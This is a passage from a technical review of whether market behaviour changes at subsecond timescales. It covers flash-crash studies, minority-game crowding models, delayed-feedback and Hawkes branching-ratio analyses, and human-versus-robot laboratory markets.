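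The result changes with shorter intervals. In a draft on 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) applied a 1.5-second window to extreme price movements and found that high-frequency firms significantly worsened the moves, while other traders helped prices withstand them. For crashes that met Nanex's definition, the evidence was ambiguous. In their published study, Desagre and colleagues followed sequences of price changes instead of fixed intervals so they could locate the start and end of each event. They found no evidence that high-frequency firms triggered the events, but found that the firms' net trading pushed prices further in the same direction during them.

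Both sets of results could be correct. A firm might make a crash worse by selling during the half second in which the price falls, then buy back over the next nine seconds and still appear to stabilise the price in a ten-second total. The shorter measurement is the relevant one for events that last less than a second.

High-frequency firms can also move a price by cancelling offers. *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018), an FCA study of British shares, used data on every order as well as every trade. In ten of the 40 events it examined, the price reached its extreme in less than a second. During these ten, high-frequency firms cancelled their offers at the best prices and did not replace them until the pressure had eased. In slower events they kept submitting offers, but at prices further from the market.

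The firms that traded mainly for clients, mostly large investment banks, also cancelled some of their best offers in the fastest events. Their share of trading rose from about 60% normally to 74% across the 40 events, while the share of high-frequency firms fell from about 30% to 21%. High-frequency firms made an average profit of £2,200 per event, but the median was only £98, so a few events produced most of the gains. These firms therefore have little obvious reason to start such events deliberately.

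The FCA's selection rules limit the comparison with the American studies. Aquilina and colleagues counted only moves of at least 1% that affected two or more trading venues, involved heavy trading and reversed by at least half within 30 minutes. They excluded cases where one large order had moved the price on a single exchange, which Golub and colleagues considered the most common type. The sample is also very small, with only ten subsecond events. But Britain had no equivalent of the Order Protection Rule, so these events did not depend on it.

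The evidence favours a short chain of reactions over the large crowd of programs that Johnson's group proposed. An order, often from a firm that trades for clients, reaches a book with few offers near the current price. High-frequency firms cancel some of the remaining offers, and some of these firms trade in the direction of the move. In at least two-fifths of the events in 2007 and 2008, a single change in the best quote met the threshold, so those events could have happened without any further reaction. Programs had more opportunity to trigger one another in longer events with many small steps. None of the three studies that identified types of trader found evidence that high-frequency firms had started the moves. However, the banks that traded most heavily in Britain also run their own fast programs, and the FCA's data could not separate those programs' orders from clients' orders.

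## Why might behaviour change when people are too slow to take part?

Johnson's group explained the extreme events it reported with a model of crowding. The group argued that people normally prevent crowding because their behaviour is more varied than that of programs, but that they are absent at timescales below about one second. Another possible explanation is that people's corrections come too late. People may stop a price from running away by noticing that it looks wrong, but a correction that takes a second cannot help with a fall that lasts half a second.

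### The crowding model

The model comes from the economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week people decide separately whether to go, knowing only the attendance in past weeks, and they enjoy the evening only if the bar is not too full. No method of prediction can work for everyone, because if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. Moro's *The Minority Game* describes how Challet and Zhang turned the puzzle into a game. In each round, an odd number of players choose between two actions, and those who make the less popular choice win. In a market the actions are buying and selling. When sellers outnumber buyers, the price falls and the buyers get a bargain.

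Johnson and colleagues use a version with N traders, who may be people or programs. Each step runs as follows:

1. Every trader sees the last m price moves as a string of bits, with 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. With m = 3 there are eight possible strings, from 000 to 111.
2. Each trader has a few strategies, drawn at random at the start. A strategy is a table that lists an action, buy or sell, for every possible string.
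3. The trader follows whichever of its strategies has the best recent score, or stays out if none has scored well enough.
4. The price rises if buyers outnumber sellers and falls if sellers outnumber buyers, by an amount that depends on the difference.
5. Every strategy that would have put its owner in the minority gains a point, and every other strategy loses one.

With m = 3 there are 256 possible tables, but many of them are nearly the same. Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, explain that a set of 2^(m+1) strategies, or 16 in this case, reproduces the main features of the game. Any two strategies in the set either disagree on every string or agree on exactly half of them. The model's behaviour depends mainly on the ratio

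η = 2^(m+1) / N,

which is the number of different strategies per trader. When η is far below 1, many traders have to share each strategy. When it is far above 1, hardly any do.

Johnson and colleagues assign subsecond trading to η below 1. They argue that a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and can use little price history, so m is small and there are few strategies. They assign slower trading to η above 1 because people have "free will" and can override their programs in many ways. They add that a longer period contains more price moves to look back on, which should make m larger.

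### How crowding enlarges price moves

A crowd of n traders who always buy or sell together acts like one very large trader, and contributes n² to the variance of the balance between buyers and sellers. Traders who use the opposite strategy, whom Hart and Johnson call an anticrowd, cancel some of the crowd's effect, so only the difference in size between the two groups affects the price.

Suppose there are 1,000 traders with two strategies each, and m = 3. On average, about 121 of them use the strategy with the highest score. Only about four use its exact opposite, which has the lowest score, because a trader uses that strategy only if both of the strategies they drew are the same one. The difference is 117. The other seven pairs of opposites have differences of about 102, 86, 70, 55, 39, 23 and 8. The squares of all eight differences add up to roughly 41,500. The square root of that sum,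 204, is the standard deviation, σ, of the number of buyers minus the number of sellers.

The calculation assumes that the random draw spreads the strategies evenly. If the draw is uneven, the opposite of a popular strategy may be popular too, and more of the orders cancel. Johnson and colleagues therefore give a range for η below 1. Its lower end is

σ = N √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / √(3 × 2^(m+1)),

and its upper end is √2 times as large. For η above 1 they give

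σ = √(N × (1 − N / 2^(m+1))).

If each trader tossed a coin instead, σ would be √N. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 traders.

| Price moves remembered (m) | Different strategies | η | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.016 | 144 to 204 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.13 | 51 to 72 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.51 | 26 to 36 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 23 |
| 14 | 32,768 | 33 | 31 |
| Coin-flipping | n/a | n/a | 32 |

When traders crowd into the same strategies, fluctuations grow in proportion to the number of traders, N. With 4,000 traders instead of 1,000 and the same 16 strategies, every crowd is four times as large, so the spread, σ, rises to between 576 and 815. If the traders flipped coins instead, their independent choices would largely cancel, and σ would only double, from 32 to 63.

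The argument also has a weakness, which can be seen in the formulas. For η below 1, σ is roughly √(N / 3η) at the lower end of the range, which exceeds the coin-flipping value only if η is less than a third. At the upper end, σ exceeds that value only if η is less than two thirds. So when η is just below 1, where Johnson and colleagues place the change, traders cause no larger swings than coin-flippers would. In the simulations that Moro summarises, the swings are smallest near η = 1. Hart and Johnson warn that the two crowded formulas are limiting cases and not strict bounds, although the 2012 preprint calls them bounds.

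Another problem is that the formulas assume nearly everyone trades at every step. In *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model of stock market*, Challet and Marsili let speculators stay out unless their results beat a threshold, while other participants traded regardless. With a positive threshold, adding speculators to a very large market eventually stopped affecting its volatility, because most of them stayed out. With a slightly negative threshold, speculators traded even at a small loss, and volatility kept rising as more joined. The outcome depended on the incentive to trade and the number of speculators, not on speed.

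Challet and Marsili also obtained power laws in crowded markets, where Johnson and colleagues predict none. In one simulation with 200 speculators for every possible piece of public information, large price changes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.4. These extreme changes disappeared when the simulated market was large enough.

### A drop and a rebound without news

The model can produce a crash from ordinary trading. Suppose the price has fallen three times in a row (000) on 20 occasions and then risen each time. Sellers were in the minority at each of those rises, so strategies that sell after 000 have gained 20 points. The next time 000 occurs, a large share of the traders sell. The price falls again, so the last three moves are still 000 and traders using these strategies keep selling. Sellers are now in the majority, so the strategies lose a point at every step. After about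 20 steps they have lost their lead and the fall ends.

In *Anatomy of extreme events in a complex adaptive system*, Jefferies, Lamper and Johnson calculated that, in the simplest case, the number of steps in the crash equals the average lead the selling strategies had built up. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a step might last two milliseconds, so a fall of 20 steps would take 40 milliseconds.

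A rebound requires a similar build-up at 111. Once the price has turned and risen three times, strategies that buy after three rises take over if they have a large enough lead. Otherwise the price stays low, which would fit the many real mini flash crashes that barely recover. Jefferies and colleagues also describe crashes that cycle through several strings, for example with four falls in every five moves. These would not count as ultrafast extreme events, which need at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction.

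Johnson and colleagues propose preventing crashes by adding traders. Traders with random strategies would reduce the size of a crash by a factor of up to √2, and traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones would reduce it about tenfold. The second method requires knowing which strategies are popular, and trading firms keep that secret.

The minority rule is questionable here. The simulated crash ends because selling with the majority loses a point, but a real trader who sells early in a fall and buys back at the bottom makes money. If the model rewarded that, the selling strategies would gain points during the fall and nothing in the scoring would end the crash. Moro accepts that the game resembles a market only conceptually.

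### Does speed make traders crowd?

Johnson and colleagues assumed the link between speed and crowding without measuring how many price moves real programs take into account or how many different strategies traders use. A fast program can still take many past price moves into account, because a firm can work out a large table of responses in advance for the program to look up. The review by Tsvetkova and her coauthors supports part of the assumption, since it reports that high-frequency strategies are less diverse than those of human traders, although they may still be too diverse for crowding.

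The number of traders also changes. If people drop out below one second, N falls and η rises. If the 26 high-frequency firms in the Nasdaq records each ran one program in a given stock, and each program remembered three price moves, η would be 16/26, or 0.62, and price swings would be between 0.7 and 1.04 times those of coin-flippers. Crowding would become severe only if each firm ran many programs or the programs remembered fewer than three moves.

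Crowding can also happen without time pressure. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven programs built on small language models repeatedly decided, independently and at the same time, whether to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them. The variance in demand can reach 7² = 49 if all seven act together, but at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 if they split into two opposing groups of three with one left over. When the resource could serve only two, allowing the programs to form groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points. Agents that chose independently at random caused the fewest overloads when the resource was scarce, but the comparison favoured them because Johnson set their chance of using the resource to its capacity divided by the number of agents, while the other programs did not know the capacity. *Three AI-agents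 walk into a bar* (2026) likewise reports that language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple baselines on similar problems.

A deeper objection is that time in the model is measured only in steps, and greater speed can change how a market behaves only if something else stays slow. If every trader and every exchange became ten times faster, the same sequence of prices would occur in a tenth of the time. A 400-millisecond crash would last 40 milliseconds. There would be more crashes per day, but no more per thousand steps, and the distribution of their sizes would not change.

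Human reaction time stays slow as machines get faster. If each step takes two milliseconds, a person who needs one second to respond misses 500 steps. Signals cannot travel much faster either. Light in optical fibre covers about 400 kilometres in two milliseconds, so a signal cannot travel between exchanges farther apart than that within a step. As machines become faster, information from distant markets is therefore more steps out of date when it arrives. A round trip across the Atlantic takes nearly 30 steps of two milliseconds, but nearly 60,000 steps of one microsecond.

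Johnson and colleagues had human reaction time in mind, but they represented people only by a larger η. A more direct model would include traders who can act only once every 500 steps. Researchers could then remove these traders without changing the number of strategies per trader and see whether crashes became more frequent.

### Corrections that arrive late

The theory of delayed feedback includes a fixed clock from the start. Let x be the gap between a price and its normal level, and suppose traders push against the gap they saw d seconds ago:

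dx/dt = −k x(t − d).

The constant k is the strength of the correction. If k is 2 per second and traders saw the price 1% too high, they push it down at 2% per second. The gap dies away only if

k × d < π/2, or about 1.57.

At this limit, the price swings up and down forever and the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The correction is therefore strongest just as the price passes its normal level, and pushes the price further past it. Above the limit, each swing is larger than the last.

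With a delay of one second and a correction strength of k = 1 per second, the price overshoots but settles. With k = 2, the correction makes the error worse, even though every push would have been right a second earlier. A program with a delay of two milliseconds could safely use any strength up to 785 per second. A person has to correct gently, which does little about a brief event. Someone who took a second to respond to the Goldman Sachs drop would have bought after the price had recovered.

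Correction is harder when the gap also grows by itself, for example because a falling price triggers more selling. If it grows at rate a, the equation becomes

dx/dt = a x(t) − k x(t − d),

and no value of k can stabilise the price unless a × d is less than 1. People with a one-second delay could contain a disturbance that takes ten seconds to grow 2.7-fold, but not one that takes a tenth of a second. Someone who anticipates the growth can do somewhat better than this rule allows.

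Delayed feedback is therefore one reason behaviour might change around human response time, whether or not the programs are simple or alike. The change need not come at exactly one second, because people take anywhere from a quarter of a second to several minutes to respond, depending on the task. The absence of people need not cause trouble either, since fast market makers can correct prices instead. It matters more if those market makers withdraw, as some high-frequency firms did in the British events the FCA studied.

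Crowding and delay can also combine. Challet and Marsili found in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* that traders in the crowded version of the game adopt strategies that have already stopped working. When a string of past results recurs, they tend to do the opposite of what they did last time.

Language models can behave in much the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of one model choose between two identical roads each day, knowing only their own recent journeys. In one run, 29 took the first road and 21 the second. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 on the second road. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every day. Journeys averaged 96 minutes across ten such runs, compared with 60 minutes for an even split. The agents had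 as much time as they needed, so day-old information and similar reasoning were enough to cause the swings.

### Slowing an exchange on purpose

In 2016, US regulators allowed the exchange IEX to delay trading messages by 350 microseconds, using a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. The delay was meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. Johnson (2017) argued in *To slow, or not to slow?* that nobody understood what such delays would do to the market as a whole.

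Johnson's evidence is half a second of trading in Suncor shares. Reports of trades on several exchanges reached the rest of the market late, in three bunches. The price changed its behaviour a few milliseconds after each one. It changed slope after the first bunch, fluctuated widely after the second and collapsed after the third. Johnson suggests that programs relying on the slower reports responded to each bunch by placing new orders, as if activity had suddenly increased.

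This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is only one example. Heavy trading might have both clogged the reporting system and moved the price, without the bunches causing the price to move. These delays also occurred before IEX introduced its coil and were of a different kind from the delay a coil adds. A coil delays every message by the same amount, so it keeps the spacing between messages and does not create bunches.

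The theory of delayed feedback suggests that the coil alone would have a small effect on stability. Adding its 0.35 milliseconds to a two-millisecond delay lowers the strongest safe correction from 785 to 668 per second. The coil wouldn't bring people back into fast trading, because a simple human reaction takes about 660 times as long as the delay it adds. If every exchange and program slowed down in the same proportion, the market would mostly behave the same way, but more slowly. Slowing only one exchange could matter more, because it changes who receives information first.

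### When machines outnumber people

Behaviour might also change because machines make up more of the population, whatever their speed. Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022), in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, modelled a large group in which everyone holds one of two opinions, counted as +1 and −1. Agents influence one another in pairs and in groups of three. In the simplest case, with one kind of agent and only groups of three, the average opinion M satisfies

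M = tanh(K M²),

where K is the strength of the influence. The average stays at zero until K reaches about 2.016, then jumps to about 0.95. In other words, an even split suddenly becomes a majority of about 97%.

In a mix of humans and AI systems, a similar jump can occur as the share of AI systems rises. The more strongly the AI systems influence one another, the smaller the share needed to cause the jump. Stronger influence among the humans raises that share. If every group of three has the same influence regardless of its members, the proportion of humans to AI systems makes no difference.

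This is a possible route to abrupt change that does not involve price histories or crowded strategies. But Contucci and colleagues chose the strengths of influence instead of estimating them from real groups, and nothing in the equations identifies either kind of agent as a machine. They also acknowledge that they ignored time completely. Their result therefore describes what happens when people become too few. It applies to people becoming too slow only if slowness removes them from the group.

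Ezaki and colleagues varied the number of people in their experiment but gave them time to respond in every round. Groups of 20 played the road game with 5, 10 or 15 language-model agents, and the other players were people. A daily message recommended the road that had been less crowded and warned that others might switch to it. The agents almost always avoided that road, and people increasingly took it. Imbalance, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (everyone on one road), averaged 0.07 with 5 agents, 0.09 with 10 and 0.26 with 15, compared with 0.09 in all-human groups.

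Imbalance increases between ten and fifteen agents mostly because too few people are left to offset them. Ten people can balance ten agents who all choose the same road, because they fill half the places. Five people cannot balance fifteen such agents, and the lowest possible imbalance is then 0.25. People compensated for the agents' crowding almost perfectly as long as there were enough people to do so. In a market that operates in less than one second, no one can react in time to compensate.

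### What counts as a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system when a condition such as temperature passes a critical value, as when water freezes. Physicists usually identify the change using an order parameter, often a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The order parameter jumps in a first-order transition and grows smoothly from zero in a continuous one. The change is perfectly sharp only in a system with infinitely many parts. A glass of water has so many molecules that its difference from an infinite system does not matter, but a market with a few dozen active programs might change only gradually.

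The opinion model of Contucci and colleagues meets this definition because its order parameter, the average opinion, jumps at a first-order transition in the limit of a very large group. The change in the mixed road groups does not meet it, because the minimum imbalance simply starts to rise once agents fill more than half the places.

Researchers disagreed about whether the minority game has a phase transition. Hart and Johnson wrote that the term is "not strictly correct" for the change between crowded and uncrowded markets, because the price swings never fall to zero. Challet and Marsili's paper on symmetry breaking looked instead at predictability, meaning how well the string of past results predicts the winning side. Predictability is zero when 2^m/N is below about 0.34, or η below about 0.68, and positive above that. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (2007) treats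 such transitions as well known, and finds that in many versions of the game they occur only if a fixed fraction of the agents learn in a suitable way. The minority game therefore does have a phase transition in predictability, and price swings are close to their smallest there.

Johnson and colleagues compared price moves of different durations, but this does not establish a phase transition in real markets. A phase transition occurs when a condition such as temperature changes, as when water freezes. Duration is a property of the price moves, not a condition of the market, and the same market produced moves that lasted 25 milliseconds and moves that lasted more than a second. Silicone putty is a closer comparison, because it bounces when dropped but spreads into a puddle if left for an hour. Physicists regard this as a gradual crossover between timescales, and a market in which people can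 influence only the slower price moves might behave similarly.

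## Do machine-only interactions have different statistics?

Johnson and colleagues reported that price statistics change abruptly rather than gradually at short durations. They tested whether the sizes of 18,520 crashes and spikes followed a power law, as price moves over longer periods often do. A power law fitted events longer than about a second well. As they added shorter events, the fit failed within a narrow range of durations, near 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They concluded that people lose their influence on prices at these speeds.

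### How to test for a power law

In a power law, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(size > x) = (x_min / x)^a,

where x_min is the smallest size the law covers and a is the exponent. With x_min at 0.8% and a = 3, one event in eight exceeds 1.6% and one in 64 exceeds 3.2%. Each doubling of size makes events rarer by the same factor, so very large ones remain possible.

Any set of events has a best-fitting power law, even if the fit is poor. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes a way to test the fit. The researcher fits a power law to the events and measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed share of events below any given size. A computer then draws many artificial samples from the fitted law, fits a new power law to each sample and measures the gap in the same way. The p-value is the fraction of artificial samples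 with a larger gap than the real events. A value near 1 means the real events match a power law more closely than most true power-law samples do. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less.

A high p-value can also mean that the sample is too small to reveal a bad fit. When Clauset and colleagues tried the test on samples from a power law and two other distributions, samples of 100 events or fewer typically passed for all three. Suppose the smallest event is 0.8% and the average is 1.4%, like the crashes Braun and colleagues measured. A power law with that average puts 1.4% of events above 5%, while an exponential distribution, whose tail falls much faster, puts 0.09% there. A sample of 100 would then have one or two events above 5% under the power law and none under the exponential, while a sample of 18,520 would have about 257 under the power law and 17 under the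 exponential.

### Why the fit might fail below a second

Johnson and colleagues applied the test to all events at least as long as a chosen threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the sample gained shorter events and kept the longer ones. Their rough published counts imply only about 200 events between 900 and 1,000 milliseconds, and probably no more than 1,000 between 1 and 1.5 seconds.

The test therefore becomes stricter as the threshold falls. The p-value could drop from near 1 to near 0 even if events of every duration had the same distribution, as long as that distribution was not exactly a power law. One control would be to draw random samples from the short events, each as small as the group of long ones, and see whether they still fail the test. The main text of the preprint does not report this control or the number of events at each threshold. It reports the same transition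 in other statistical measures but does not name them.

Pooling events of different durations creates another problem. If the events of each duration followed a power law, but the exponent changed steadily with duration, the pooled events would not follow a single power law. A gradual change in the exponent could then look like a breakdown of the power law once the sample was large enough to reveal the poor fit.

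The selection rule may also distort the sizes. Ten one-cent price changes exceed 0.8% of any share price below $12.50, so low-priced shares cannot produce the smallest events on the list. If these shares were more common among the shorter events, the sizes would depart from a power law for reasons unrelated to human reactions. Exchange mechanics could have a similar effect, because longer events are more likely to contain several orders. The break might mark the point where events change from single sweep orders to sequences of orders.

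The match with human response times is also loose. The chess grandmaster's 650 milliseconds do not include the time taken to make a move, so even a trader that quick should begin to influence crashes somewhat later than 650 milliseconds. To explain the later break for spikes, Johnson and colleagues suggest that most traders own shares and treat a fall as more urgent than a rise. But short sellers lose money in a spike, so they have reason to act quickly too.

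Even the longest events in the test lasted only 1.5 seconds, which barely gives people time to take part. A better comparison would include moves that last ten seconds or several minutes. Filimonov and Sornette (2014), in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, measured slower runs of losses and gains in the most heavily traded stock-index futures (contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date). They used data from 2005 to 2011 in steps of 30 seconds and ignored small reversals. Most runs followed a power law, but the largest, including the crash of 6 May 2010, were bigger than it predicts. People had time to trade during these runs, so a departure from a power law does not show that only machines were involved.

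Sornette calls such outliers "dragon-kings" and argues that they have a different cause from smaller events. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, his example from outside finance is Paris, which is several times larger than one would predict from the sizes of other French cities. Johnson and colleagues expected a different kind of departure, because their crowding model does not produce price changes of all sizes. The p-value alone cannot distinguish missing sizes from a few outliers.

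No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the 2012 test. Henrichs and colleagues had precise enough time stamps for 2014 and 2021, but they did not fit power laws to their events. The evidence for the breaks at 650 and 950 milliseconds therefore comes from a single dataset, and sample size alone might explain them.

### How much activity does earlier activity trigger?

Another possible signature is the share of market activity that earlier activity triggers. If programs mostly react to one another, this share should be high. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated it with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use the same idea for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate of events at time t is

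λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the rate of events that arrive from outside, such as reactions to news, and the sum covers all earlier events. The function φ describes how strongly an event at time tᵢ still raises the rate. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that each event directly triggers.

If n is 0.3, an outside event triggers 0.3 others on average, which trigger 0.09 more, and so on. The average size of the whole cluster is

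1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n),

or about 1.4 events. It rises to 5 when n is 0.8 and to 20 when n is 0.95. The share of all events that earlier events triggered is also equal to n. At n = 1, which physicists call the critical point, the average cluster has no finite size.

Filimonov and Sornette applied the model to futures on the S&P 500 index from 1998 to 2010. They treated each change in the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer, as an event. In windows of 10 to 30 minutes, their estimates of n were about 0.3 until 2000, reached 0.6 by 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. The rise coincided with the spread of automated trading. The estimates were clearly lower when they kept the number of price changes each day but shuffled their times, so more frequent price changes did not explain the rise.

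However, the time stamps were precise only to one second, and Filimonov and Sornette placed events at random within each second. Their estimates therefore show that activity became more clustered over seconds and minutes, but cannot show whether it behaves differently over times shorter than human response time.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the rise in n. They studied the same futures from 1998 to 2011 with millisecond time stamps and fitted the model to two months at a time. They also let the influence of each event fade slowly, as a power law, whereas Filimonov and Sornette had used a much faster exponential decay. With these changes, n was close to 1 throughout, but the shortest reaction time fell exponentially, roughly in line with the growth in computer speed.

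A market with a constant n can appear to become more reactive if its reactions speed up. In the fit by Hardiman and colleagues, the influence of an event fades roughly as t^(−1.15) for the first quarter of an hour or so. If that held throughout, the fraction of triggered events still to come after time T would be

(τ₀ / T)^0.15,

where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time. The table applies this formula to four values of τ₀.

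| Shortest reaction time | Triggered within 1 second | Triggered within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0% | 68% |
| 100 milliseconds | 29% | 77% |
| 10 milliseconds | 50% | 84% |
| 1 millisecond | 65% | 88% |

So a 30-minute window captures more of the triggering as reactions speed up, although the total stays the same. Hardiman and colleagues confirmed the problem by generating artificial data with n = 1 and progressively shorter reaction times. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to it, the estimates were below 1 and rose over the years, much as the estimates from real data had. Both groups agree that short-term triggering increased. The table also shows how most triggered activity could become too fast for humans to respond to without an abrupt change at one second.

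Filimonov and Sornette replied that the value near 1 was a product of the method. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), they generated events that did not trigger one another but arrived at a rate that changed from time to time. The model treated the busy periods as clusters of triggered events and estimated n at about 1, when the true value was 0. Fitting two months at once is particularly risky because trading activity changes so much over that time. Short windows lead to estimates of n that are too low, because they miss triggering that began before the window opened.

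Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) also conceded, in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, that the conclusion holds only if Hawkes processes represent markets exactly, which they doubted. According to *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data from the Chicago exchange operator CME, a fit of n = 1 indicates a problem with the data or the model rather than a truly critical market.

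More data may not settle how close a market is to n = 1. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, proved that for long-memory processes near this point, precision depends on N(1 − n)², where N is the number of events. With a million events and an estimate of 0.999, this quantity is 1, too small to determine how far n is from 1. The data could not reliably distinguish n = 0.999, where the average cluster would be 1,000 events, from n = 0.998, where it would be 500.

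Combining data from different exchanges can also create false triggering. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, examined eight heavily traded US stocks over 14 months in 2016 and 2017. When a price rises by one cent, the new bid on one exchange often reaches the combined feed before another exchange has removed its old offer. The feed then shows a bid equal to the best offer for less than a millisecond before it shows the new price. It therefore records one price move as two, and a Hawkes model treats the second as triggered by the first.

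States shorter than a millisecond made up about half of all recorded changes. Before Lee removed them, the data showed about three times as much triggering within one second. The remaining triggering ran from about 10 milliseconds to 30 seconds, which includes reactions too fast for anyone and others slow enough for most people. This artefact is too short to explain Johnson's breaks at several hundred milliseconds, but it shows that data processing can easily produce patterns that look like machine behaviour.

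Recent estimates of n do not rank markets by how automated they are. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) finds n of about 0.75 for Bitcoin, and cites values near 1 for stock indices and between 0.4 and 0.7 for commodities such as sugar and wheat. These figures come from different methods, so small differences mean little. Even a reliable n would measure how much events trigger one another, regardless of whether people or programs were responsible.

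### Price jumps with and without news

The branching ratio might still help to distinguish jumps that arise inside a market from reactions to news. Filimonov and Sornette compared two steep falls in 2010. On 27 April, a credit-rating agency downgraded Greek government debt, and the ratio stayed within its normal range. During the crash of 6 May, the ratio rose from about 0.72 to 0.95, which increases the average cluster from 3.6 events to 20. It was already unusually high about 15 minutes before the peak.

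However, two falls are too few to establish a warning signal, and a later result from another market is discouraging. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports values close to 1 in both calm and stressed periods of electricity trading. The average difference was 0.0025, and only 53.5% of contracts had a higher value under stress.

The shape of a jump may be more informative. In *Exogenous and endogenous price jumps belong to different dynamical classes* (2022), Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen matched news reports with order-book data for 300 stocks. Volatility rose abruptly after news and then faded. Without news, it usually grew faster and faster before the jump and faded more slowly afterwards. The difference was clear enough to classify large jumps without the news reports.

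This method may not carry over to subsecond events. It identifies jumps that start inside the market by the gradual build-up before them, but a large order that meets a thin order book moves the price at once, even without news. Such a jump would look like a reaction to news. The widening spreads that Henrichs and colleagues found before extreme events might be an alternative sign of build-up.

### What ordinary machine-only trading looks like

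Studies of extreme events leave out nearly all fast trading. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, looked at ordinary price movements in a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that both track the S&P 500 index. The two prices move together almost perfectly over minutes, but in 2011 the correlation between their changes was only about 0.1 over 10 milliseconds and 0.01 over one millisecond.

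This correlation can vanish even when markets are working normally. When one price changes, the other cannot follow until a signal has travelled between the cities, which takes about four milliseconds at the speed of light. Until then, a program can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one at a profit. These opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven milliseconds in 2011. The statistics of fast and slow trading do differ here, but the boundary between them moved as machines became faster, while human response time stayed the same.

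Programs also race for such opportunities within a single exchange. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied these races using London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts, which the usual market records omit. Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies in London, had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and together made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses.

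The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price change. At one race a minute, a stock has more than 100,000 a year, while Henrichs and colleagues found nearly six extreme events per US stock in 2014. The markets and years differ, but there appear to be tens of thousands of races for every extreme event. A theory of machine-only trading also has to explain why nearly all of these races end without an extreme event.

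### A change of regime or a change of scale?

The evidence fits a gradual change of scale better than a new regime below one second. The correlation between related prices disappears at very short intervals, but signal and computer speeds determine how short those intervals are. Faster trading also moved more triggering into shorter intervals, without any clear break at human response time. Only the power-law test points to such a break, and its method does not rule out simpler explanations.

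Repeating that test across several years would help show whether human response time or machine speed causes the breaks. As machines become faster, breaks caused by human response time should stay between half a second and one second, while those caused by machine speed should move to shorter durations. Researchers would need to compare equal numbers of events in separate duration bands, from milliseconds to minutes, and adjust the 0.8% threshold for volatility and share price.

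Researchers would also need to know when people were trading. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms to record whether a person or an algorithm was responsible for each investment decision and its execution. With access to these records, researchers could measure how soon people's orders begin to arrive after a sudden price move, and whether the distribution of sizes changes at that point. If it changed at the same duration in stocks that people hardly trade, human reactions would probably not be the cause.

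## What happens when people trade with faster machines in the laboratory?

In a laboratory market, researchers know whether a person or a program placed each order, information that is missing from public price records. They can also set how fast the programs act while keeping the rest of the market the same. This lets them separate the effect of speed from the volatility, low share prices and exchange rules that complicate the evidence from real trading.

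Most of these experiments follow a method that the economist Vernon Smith introduced in 1962. Buyers and sellers receive assignments, which are units of an imaginary good to buy or sell, each with a private price limit. A buyer with a limit of 230 who pays 205 earns 25. Anyone can post or accept an offer at any time, as on a stock exchange. Together the limits determine an equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers will supply, so researchers know what the price should be. They measure how far trades are from that price and how efficient the market is, which is the share of the possible profit that traders earn.

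### Who trades with whom

A month after Johnson's group released its preprint, the Foresight project commissioned a laboratory test from the University of Bristol. *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2013) describes 24 ten-minute markets run on a single day. Each had six students and six trading programs, or robots, split equally into buyers and sellers. Every student had a robot counterpart that received the same assignments at the same time. The robots in each market all acted at one set interval of 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds, so only the fastest setting was clearly beyond human reaction speed. A participant's screen crashed in one market, which left 23 for analysis.

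If speed made no difference, half of all trades should be between two people or two robots, because every buyer faces three human sellers and three robot sellers. The share was 58.5% with the fastest robots, 54.2% with one-second robots, 53.5% with five-second robots and 47.5% with the slowest. Only the 58.5% share differed significantly from 50%. At the 144 trades expected in each market, it amounts to about 12 more such trades than chance would produce. Even with the fastest robots, more than 40% of trades paired a person with a robot.

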